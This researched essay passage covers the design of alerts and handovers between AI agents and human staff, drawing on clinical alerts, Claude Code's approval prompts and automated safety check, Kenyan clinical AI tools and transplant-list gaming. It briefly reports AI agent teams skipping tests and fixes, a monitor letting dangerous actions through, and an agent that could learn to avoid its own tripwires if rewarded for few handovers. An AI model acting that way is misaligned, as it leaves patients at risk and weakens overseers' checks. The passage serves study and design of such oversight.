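One reason is that the alerts could add little. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those unaided. The researchers had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, which was more than the alerts could have produced even if dispatchers had acted on every one. A rough interval for the true effect runs from a loss of two points to a gain of seven, so the alerts may have helped a little.

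Dispatchers were also free to ignore the alerts, only 17.8% of which were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. In the alert group, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with the warning on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers also took calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them, which would hide some of the alerts' effect.

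Acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but required 1,519 extra full cardiac arrest responses, or 28 for each additional arrest caught. Lights-and-sirens dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. Many services would probably accept that tradeoff, but the dispatchers had to judge one alert at a time, and more than four in five were false.

The clinic's handovers should add more than these alerts did, because a dispatcher is already on the line when an alert appears, whereas no clinician reads a message unless the agent hands it over. The Danish result applies more directly to an agent that only advises someone already handling the case. A useful measure for such an agent is how many target events its alerts caught that the person would have missed.

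### Override rates and alert fatigue

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%. For intensive care monitors, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms need no action.

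Such figures don't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. Under setting A, a clinician who judged every handover correctly would still dismiss 92% of them as needless. The important measure is how often staff dismiss correct alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%, a range too wide for a designer to base predictions on.

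Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If staff override every type equally often, fatigue is a likely cause. If staff override one type much more than the rest, they may be misjudging that type, and reducing the total number of alerts may not help.

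The clinic could measure this by adding 20 urgent test messages a month to the queue, with the staff's agreement, and having the software identify each one as a test after somebody has dealt with it. Over three months, staff who act on 95% of urgent messages should miss about three of the 60 tests, while staff who act on 80% would miss about twelve. The tests would take less than two hours of staff time a month.

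### Approving commands by habit

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, which amounts to a tripwire with a very low threshold. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% has the same weakness as an override rate, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. A model that reviews each action before it runs stopped 89% of the same commands.

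The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. If a person had reviewed every command in addition to the check, the number of blocked commands would therefore have risen from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They missed about five in six even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main problem. It may not explain the drop either, because each tester saw only one planted command. The drop therefore compares different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest.

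Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in an article explaining why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with a live customer database would probably check commands more carefully, though it's unclear how much more. Real users don't seem to value the prompts much either. About 48% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let nearly any command through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

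Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in the kind of work they were doing.

Users may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% isn't a detection rate. It still suggests that people engage when they are asked rarely and about something they have a view on. On that reasoning, the payments agent should show the accounts team one list of Friday's payments, with the unusual ones at the top, instead of asking for 300 separate approvals, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

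### Red, yellow and green alerts in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes alerts that eventually changed what clinicians did. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o at fixed points in the visit and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a small bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

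In a study of 39,849 visits, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it for the others without showing them its alerts. The study's most useful measure is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which a problem was still red at the tool's last check. In the first weeks this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

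Some of the causes were technical. Replies had become so slow that they arrived after clinicians had made their decisions, so Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Colleagues who used the tool well also coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and clinicians saw how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

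The same model issues the alerts and decides whether they are resolved, so a clinician might clear a red by writing a fuller note. Outside physicians therefore rated a sample of visits without knowing which group each came from:

| Errors, compared with clinicians without the tool | First month | After fixes and coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
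| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

Three of the four improved, although the intervals for the two periods overlap. The fixes and the coaching came close together, so nobody can tell which did more. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

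In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool raised several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Penda couldn't determine whether the clinician saw them, because at the time red alerts weren't reliably visible and the software didn't record acknowledgements.

A later randomised trial in the same network had a less encouraging result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so a modest benefit is still possible.

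An expert panel in that trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial added no incentives or enforcement. The low rate of full adherence fits the view that alerts need support from managers, but the trial had no coached group for comparison.

Following every alert would be the wrong goal, because the panel judged 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted the advice at least partly in 59% of those visits, though follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. Asking a clinician to look at a case is safer in this respect than recommending a treatment, because a clinician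 who agrees too readily to look loses only a few minutes.

### Sorting the handovers in two steps

Penda's colours keep doubtful cases visible without interrupting clinicians. The first version had only red pop-ups, so clinicians couldn't see moderately severe problems. The version before the trial also lacked the green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Early on, a red alert appeared whenever part of the patient's history was missing. Penda relaxed that rule because clinicians in a busy clinic couldn't have met it.

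A clinic can also have someone screen the agent's handovers before they reach a clinician. Suppose a nurse spends one minute on each of setting B's 5,144 handovers, passing on 95% of the urgent ones and 15% of the others. The clinicians then see about 927 messages, a fifth of them urgent. If they act on 95% of the urgent ones, the clinic helps 175 patients, four more than under setting A. The work takes 163 hours in total, 86 for nurses and 77 for clinicians.

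The arrangement depends on the nurse, who now has the tiring job. If the nurse passed on 80% of the urgent messages instead of 95%, the clinic would help only 147 patients, fewer than under either setting without a nurse. The arrangement beats setting A only if the nurse passes on at least 93%. The clinic should therefore put its invented test messages in the nurse's queue as well.

Software can do the second sorting, with the same kind of loss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower review of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. Because the second stage can only clear flagged actions, it can't catch dangers that the first stage missed.

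### What the handover message contains

Clinicians who have five minutes for a message shouldn't spend three of them finding out why they have it. For each alert, AI Consult returns a colour, the reason for it and an action to consider. A handover from the clinic's agent needs somewhat more, because the clinician hasn't met the patient:

- the cue that fired, with the patient's own sentence;
- what the agent asked and the patient hasn't answered;
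- what the agent has already done or told the patient;
- the decision the clinician has to make, and by when;
- the whole conversation, one click away.

The handover message should begin with the patient's own sentence. If it begins with the agent's summary, and the summary says that the patient "seems stable", the clinician may stop reading there, distracted by the same reassuring facts that distract models. This is an inference from how models miss cues, since none of these studies compared two versions of a handover message.

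Staff need a quick way to record what they did. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the usual reasons for overriding a drug alert, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into alert fatigue. Buttons for "phoned the patient", "booked for today" and "no action needed" would be more informative. hamel.dev also recommends recording whether the person had enough context and whether the handover was necessary. If a clinician often has to open the full conversation to understand a case, that shows the designer what the message lacks.

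Timing is also part of the design. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to retract them. The clinic's agent should likewise hand over before it sends the patient an answer that a clinician may have to contradict.

One case should produce only one open handover. During testing at Penda, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes and produce another red alert. An agent that sends a new handover each time a worried patient sends another message would create the same loop.

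### Who owns the handover

If a handover goes to an inbox that twelve clinicians share, each may assume that someone else has opened it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs in teams of AI agents.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions included a sensitivity target of at least 95% and a cost limit that made the target impossible to meet, so the models had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

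The team's program was 35 to 59 percentage points less sensitive than the single agent's with three of the five models, while the gap was one to five points with the other two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Those behaviours statistically accounted for most of the gap.

The researchers then made one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This raised sensitivity by about 26 points over the ordinary team, averaged across models, but it worked well with only three of the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Of the several remedies they tried, this was the most reliable, both here and in a second task, where agents built a news recommender.

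Three measures didn't reliably close the gap: telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, having agents review one another's work, and requiring any agent with a safety concern to escalate it to the manager. The escalation rule is itself a tripwire, and it probably failed because an agent that had never run the whole program had no concern to report.

All the models came from one company, and a clinic's staff aren't AI agents, so this is only indirect evidence about people. The remedy requires so little effort that indirect evidence is enough to justify adopting it. The clinic can name one clinician per shift who owns every open handover, give that person the authority to interrupt a colleague or call a patient in, and write down when a handover counts as dealt with. The handover should show the owner's name, and ownership should pass to the next shift only when the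 next owner accepts it.

### What the agent does while nobody answers

When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user to ask, the process ends.

Ending the process is safe when the agent's own action is the danger. A payments agent that gets no reply can hold the payment, and the worst result is usually a late fee and an annoyed supplier. It should never treat silence as approval, however long it waits. It can process other invoices in the meantime, provided none depends on the disputed one.

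The clinic's agent has the opposite problem, because a heart attack continues whether or not the agent stops. A handover there needs a deadline and a backup person. Suppose the owner answers 90% of urgent handovers within 30 minutes. Of setting A's 180 a month, 18 would miss that deadline. If a backup then answers 90% of those, about two remain. This assumes that the two people miss handovers independently, which is doubtful at night, when both may be asleep. A backup at another site, or a service that already works nights, would make that assumption more realistic.

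The patient also needs to know about the wait. As soon as the tripwire fires, the agent can send a fixed text, written in advance by clinicians, to tell the patient that no clinician has read the message yet and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance now. "Your message has been passed to our team" is also true, but a patient with chest pain may take it as a reason to stay home and wait.

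## People who learn the trigger words

Suppose a patient waits a day for an answer about a prescription, then mentions chest pain in her next message and gets a phone call within ten minutes. She has learned how the clinic's tripwire works, and she may mention chest pain again the next time she is in a hurry. Another patient, who only wants an appointment, mentions chest pain, gets a text telling him when to call an ambulance, and leaves the symptom out of his next request.

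If people do what the first patient does and add a trigger phrase to 5% of the clinic's 19,800 non-urgent messages, setting A produces about 890 extra handovers a month. That brings the total to 3,051, which would take 254 clinician-hours, and the clinic can spare 200. Staff who open handovers in order of arrival would reach about 142 of the 180 urgent patients the tripwire caught.

Avoidance does the same damage with far fewer people. If 38 of those 180 patients leave out the symptom that would have triggered a handover, staff again reach only 142, even if nobody exaggerates. Omissions are also harder to notice than invented symptoms, which a clinician sees and may recognise. A message that omits a symptom stays among the kept messages, where only an audit or a later hospital record might reveal the omission.

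If a person reviews every ordinary payment above \$5,000, a buyer in a hurry can avoid the review by asking the supplier to split a \$9,000 invoice in two. People can also switch accounts. The Tumbler Ridge suspect had a second account that OpenAI didn't know about.

### What patients say they do

In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, an interview study of young people assessed by British mental health services, some participants described raising their questionnaire scores to what they believed would qualify them for help. One young man gave nearly every item a 10 because he thought a lower score would rule him out. Others felt they had to exaggerate for anyone to understand how bad things were, so someone who inflated their score could still need help. The study also describes participants understating their answers to questions about risk.

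Interviews like these explain why people change their answers, but they can't show how many do. The incentive certainly exists elsewhere, although the following examples don't show how often people act on it. On an emergency call about chest pain, saying that the patient is clammy is enough to get an ambulance sent with lights and sirens, and a caller may remember that from a previous call. A family doctor who knows the criteria on an urgent referral form can describe a borderline patient in terms that meet them.

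Patients using online consultation forms have a reason to answer "no" to emergency questions, since a "yes" may send them to hospital when they wanted their own doctor. The comments in *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care?* show irritation with these questions rather than attempts to game them. One woman complained of being asked "Are you breathing? Are you bleeding uncontrollably? Has your heart stopped?" A patient who finds the questions absurd may click "no" to all of them without reading, which would look the same in the log as deliberate avoidance.

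### Words that fire without their meaning

Patients can also set off a tripwire unintentionally. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, gave language models the transcripts of 1,057 real conversations between triage nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals. The study left out the two most urgent of five triage levels, so the models had to separate urgent patients at level 3 from less urgent ones at levels 4 and 5. The nurses' decisions were the reference standard, and emergency physicians who rechecked 50 of those decisions agreed with 46.

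The three most accurate models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all over-triaged the same 26 patients. In one case the nurse was wrong. Thirteen of the others had minor injuries and had mentioned pain or bleeding. The models also tended to treat even slight head injuries, small nosebleeds and blood in the urine from a bladder infection as urgent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to words such as "pain", "bleeding" and "head injury".

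That is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. Nearly everyone with an injury mentions pain, so finding the word in thirteen errors doesn't show that it caused them. Rerunning the same conversations without the word would test this directly. The figure of 26 is also a poor measure of how common over-triage was, because it counts only errors that all three models made. Gemini 2.5 Flash over-triaged about 33 of the 296 less urgent patients and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 227.

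All these models are well behind today's. Still, if an innocent mention of bleeding can make a minor case look urgent, a deliberate mention probably can too, even from a patient who isn't good at lying.

These three models also all under-triaged the same 36 patients. Twelve had come from another clinic or hospital, but this wasn't in the conversation. Some of the others played down their symptoms, which can mislead a model whether or not the patient intends it.

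### Doctors and the heart transplant list

The best-measured case of people adjusting to a rule involves doctors who treat patients on the American waiting list for heart transplants. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) replaced the list's three levels of urgency with six. A patient's level depends largely on treatment, on the assumption that sicker patients need stronger support. A balloon pump, which doctors thread into the main artery to help the heart push blood, can qualify a patient for status 2, the second-highest level. If doctors treat the same patient with drugs instead, the patient generally ranks lower.

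So a doctor can add the cue. Carmack and Messick (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, report that people warned OPTN about this before the change, noting that a balloon pump is easier to insert than the other devices. OPTN tightened the criteria for the pump and went ahead. *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, a 2018 OPTN ethics paper, discusses doctors who step up treatment to gain priority for their patients, though it relies on a perception within the profession as evidence that the practice was common.

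Practice changed within months. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared patients listed in the winter after the change with those listed a year earlier. The share treated with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on low-dose drug treatment fell by 18. The share in status 2 was 14 points higher than it would have been in the earlier group under the new rules. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Colvin, Smith and colleagues) found that patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, received 8.8% of heart transplants in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019.

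A rise like that could reflect a general change in medicine, so a comparison group helps. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) looked at 384 admissions for heart failure so severe that the heart couldn't supply the body. Seven of the 14 hospital units were at American transplant centres, where a temporary device could now earn a patient priority:

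| Share of admissions treated with a temporary device | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| American transplant centres | 32 of 126 (25.4%) | 52 of 122 (42.6%) |
| Other American and Canadian units | 13 of 53 (24.5%) | 20 of 83 (24.1%) |

Device use rose only where it could affect a patient's place on the list. The numbers are small, though, so the gap between the two changes, about 18 percentage points, has a wide interval of roughly −1 to 36.

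### Gaming or real need

None of this shows that anyone lied. The patients had failing hearts and the pumps were real. In *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, White, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a kinder explanation, that centres listed sicker patients because they now expected to get them a heart in time, and better devices kept those patients well enough for surgery. Among high-urgency patients who weren't on ECMO, the share who died or became too ill while waiting fell from 19% to 7%. Three-year survival after transplant hardly changed, at 86% and 85%.

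The evidence that these patients were sicker is weak. At listing, the heart's output and a blood marker of liver function were about the same in both periods, and the share of patients on a ventilator fell from 7% to 2%. The share with balloon pumps rose from 15% to 33%, but that can't count as evidence of need when the question is why doctors were using the pumps. The fall in deaths fits both explanations, because waits became much shorter and adding healthier patients to a group also lowers its death rate.

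Death rates among pump patients are more informative. When OPTN wrote the policy, these patients died on the list about as often as others who would qualify for status 2. Afterwards, Carmack and Messick report, their death rate was closer to that of status 3 patients. The more likely reason for the change is that doctors began using pumps in patients who were less ill. A pump that works well would also keep deaths low, but it would have done so before 2018 too.

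The cases hardest to explain as ordinary care appear in *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, which covers patients with stiff, thickened or malformed hearts. Most were in status 4 when listed, but patients tended to be in status 2 by transplant, apparently because they were given balloon pumps, although the treatments that earn priority generally don't help these conditions. Their doctors may have had a fair complaint that a ranking based on devices understates how ill such patients are. If so, a pump that doesn't help the patient may still be the quickest way to correct the ranking.

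Priority-seeking therefore probably explains a good part of the rise, but nobody can say how much. One popular comparison exaggerates the rise because its two percentages cover different groups. Balloon pumps accounted for 45% of status 2 listings after the change, compared with 13% of all patients on the list before it.

### Asking for proof

OPTN (2023) addressed this by requiring hospitals that request status 2 for a patient on a balloon pump to also show that they first tried drugs to strengthen the heartbeat and that the drugs failed. Carmack and Messick checked 2,206 earlier pump listings and found that between 65% and 83% would not have met the new requirement, depending on which records they used. Doctors had no reason to try the drugs first, or to record doing so, before the rule required it, so these percentages don't measure the share of doctors who were gaming the list.

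Requiring proof that drugs have failed also causes problems. The rule had to exempt emergencies, since a dying patient can't wait for a drug to fail. After public comment, OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) added an exemption for patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Both exemptions are humane, but a determined doctor could cite either one on the form to get around the requirement. The rule took effect in September 2025, nearly two years after OPTN's board approved it.

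OPTN wisely applied the requirement to similar devices as well. In 2024, before the rule began, a small heart pump called Impella overtook the balloon pump as the most common temporary device at transplant, though partly because the registry changed how it classifies devices. A requirement for balloon pumps alone would still have left an obvious substitute. For the same reason, the payments agent should add up everything a supplier receives in a month, so that splitting an invoice gains nothing.

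When to ask for proof depends on what the claim gets the patient. Hospitals can also request a higher status for a patient by arguing that the patient is as ill as others who have it. The patient gets that status at once, and a regional board reviews the request later. In *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found that 3,007 of 11,508 such patients (26.1%) had a new heart before the board received the paperwork. The board later denied 174 of those 3,007 patients' requests. Nobody can take back a transplanted heart, so Ahn and colleagues want review to come first.

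A payment is like a heart in this respect, so the agent should check a claim before sending the money. Five minutes of a clinician's time is different, so when a patient reports chest pain, the clinic's agent should pass the message to a clinician first and ask follow-up questions while it waits in the queue. The answers can move the message up the queue but shouldn't remove it.

### Other defences and what they cost

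Judging the meaning of a message instead of its words helps mainly with false alarms from people who mean no deception. Asking whether the bleeding is still going on and how heavy it is, for example, rules out a nosebleed that stopped an hour ago. It does nothing against a patient who knows how to describe a heavy bleed they don't have. General advice to the model also has unpredictable effects. Lee and colleagues tried a second prompt that included three examples and told the models to avoid under-triage when unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash became far more cautious, and its specificity fell from 88.9% to 33.1%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cautious and caught fewer urgent patients than with the first prompt.

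A tripwire is harder to game when it relies on records the user can't edit. The payments agent already uses one, the bank account on file. For heart transplants, Ahn and colleagues suggest a risk score built mostly from blood tests, which they describe as independent of the choice of treatment. That is nearly right. The score ignores balloon pumps, but it counts ECMO and some surgically implanted devices, so a doctor could still raise it by choosing one of those. The clinic's records are less complete. A past heart attack on file is a good reason to take chest pain more seriously, but not finding one is little reassurance, because many people who have a heart attack have never had one before.

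Keeping the criteria private works better against fraud than in medicine. The accounts team can keep its limit for human review secret, and can also review one in fifty smaller payments at random so that staying under the limit isn't entirely safe. The clinic, however, wants patients to know that a heavy feeling in the arm matters, because a patient who doesn't know may never mention it. The criteria also become less secret over time, because anyone who writes often can work them out from the replies.

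The most promising defence is to make exaggeration pointless. The clinic could add a button for "I'd like a person to read this" and promise a reply by a stated time. Respondents in *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care?* often didn't know when anyone would call them back, and one asked for a day and a time. If the senders of the 990 exaggerated messages pressed the button instead, and a receptionist spent two minutes on each request, the work would take 33 hours and save clinicians about 74. The button would also attract people who would never have exaggerated, and if that tripled the requests, the receptionist would need 99 hours. Many clinics would probably still prefer that to losing 74 hours of clinicians' time, though none of these studies tested such a button.

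An easy route also helps discourage avoidance. A patient who expects "yes" to end the form and send him to hospital has a reason to answer "no". If "yes" brings a call from a nurse instead, he has less reason to lie.

### Why penalties are dangerous

Staff who feel deceived may want to put suspected exaggerators at the back of the queue. Even if they wrongly suspected only one truthful patient in ten, they would move 18 of the 180 people with real emergencies who were urgently handed over in setting A to the back, in addition to the 20 emergencies the tripwire already misses.

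A penalty based on past behaviour would punish many honest patients, mainly those who are more likely than most to have an emergency. Setting A wrongly flags a tenth of non-urgent messages even when everyone is honest. If the clinic downgraded anyone with three needless handovers in a year, and false alarms struck at random, it would downgrade about 11% of honest patients who write once a month and about 90% of those who write every week, who are often the sickest.

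Warning people about false alarms would also teach them to keep quiet. Some of the young people in the British interviews already worried that they weren't unwell enough, which may put people off seeking help at all. A patient who has been warned may wait another hour before reporting chest pain. When one person causes many needless handovers, the clinic should ask what that person was trying to get and whether the ordinary route was too slow.

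The agent may also learn to avoid triggering its own tripwires if its developers reward it for making few handovers. The clinic should keep counting handovers so it can plan staffing, but the handover rate should never be part of the agent's reward.

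## Keeping a tripwire accurate over time

A tripwire can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to game it. Drift is a change over time in how well a tripwire performs, without a deliberate change to its rule. The clinic's agent could drift for four reasons, all of which have caused trouble in medicine: different patients write in, patients describe the same problems differently, the agent's model or prompt changes, or staff change their minds about which messages should be handed over.

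When the mix of cases changes, the same facts can mean a different level of risk. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) describes how predictions of heart disease in England became less accurate over the years, probably because more people were taking statins.

The way patients are described can change even when the patients don't. The supplement cites insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the time the country adopted a new set of diagnosis codes. The frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care also suddenly got worse after a switch to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The clinic could cause the same problem with a new web form. A patient who has to pick "prescriptions"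 from a menu may no longer explain that the tablets are for chest pain.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a 38-point gap between two related models, which suggests that an update can move an agent's threshold. A clinic that rents its model may not control when updates happen. Mount Sinai similarly warns that its test of ChatGPT Health covered only a single point in time.

People's standards also change. After American health authorities introduced new codes and payment groups for sepsis, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate fell. Hospitals were presumably applying the label to milder cases, so a sepsis alert's accuracy would have appeared to change even if it had fired on the same patients. OpenAI deliberately made a similar change when it loosened its criteria for police referrals.

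Slow drift can have several of these causes at once. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

### Epic's sepsis alert before and during the pandemic

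The best-documented case of drift in a medical alert involves a model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to American hospitals. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it to alert staff.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. The model sent alerts in 6,971 of them (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model sorted patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic reported.

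Drift doesn't explain that gap. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures and didn't measure the model until years later might have concluded that it had deteriorated, when it had never performed that well there. Each site needs its own baseline from before launch to recognise drift later.

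Then Covid-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts around each health system's first case, with at most one alert per patient per day:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
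| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, but the number of alerts was still within its usual range, so monitoring only the count would have missed the change.

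Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Having fewer healthy patients could raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the patients who left had an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker or different patients, presumably many with Covid.

The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, because nurses reported too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these authors chairs the committee that made the decision. Their explanation is plausible, but Wong, Cao and colleagues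 didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether the extra alerts were wrong. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even correct alerts can overwhelm a busy ward, and that the hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. The pause could therefore be justified even if the extra alerts were correct.

### How the revised model performed

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version in the same places. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%:

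| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients got no usable warning, and counting them as misses lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

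The new version is clearly better than the old one, but a threshold from one hospital would be badly wrong in another. The likelihood ratio of an alert is about 3.5 at Michigan and 15 at MetroHealth, so base rates alone don't explain the difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that start in hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original version did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An alert could therefore get worse after a hospital opens a cancer ward, even if the software doesn't change.

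The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. At Michigan, 13% of the patients who ever crossed the threshold developed sepsis during their stay. But of the individual scores above the threshold, only about 2% were followed by sepsis within four hours. If a hospital switched from the first measure to the second between reports, its alert would appear to have become much less accurate even if its performance hadn't changed.

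### England's lower threshold for cancer referrals

Positive predictive value can also fall because of a deliberate decision. Since 2000, family doctors in England have been able to urgently refer patients with red flags for cancer to a specialist. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, lowered the threshold for urgent referral from a 5% risk of cancer to 3%.

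The figures below come from Smith, Sansom and colleagues (2021), in *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, and from NHS England. The conversion rate is the share of urgent referrals that lead to a cancer diagnosis (a positive predictive value). The detection rate is the share of treated cancers that came through urgent referral (a form of sensitivity).

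| Year ending March | Referrals per 100,000 people | Conversion rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,730 | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| 2020 | 4,219 | 6.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | 5,071 | 6.0% | 55.6% |

The detection rate suggests that doctors were finding a larger share of cancers, as expected with a lower referral threshold. Someone who saw only the conversion rate would conclude that doctors had become much worse at choosing whom to refer.

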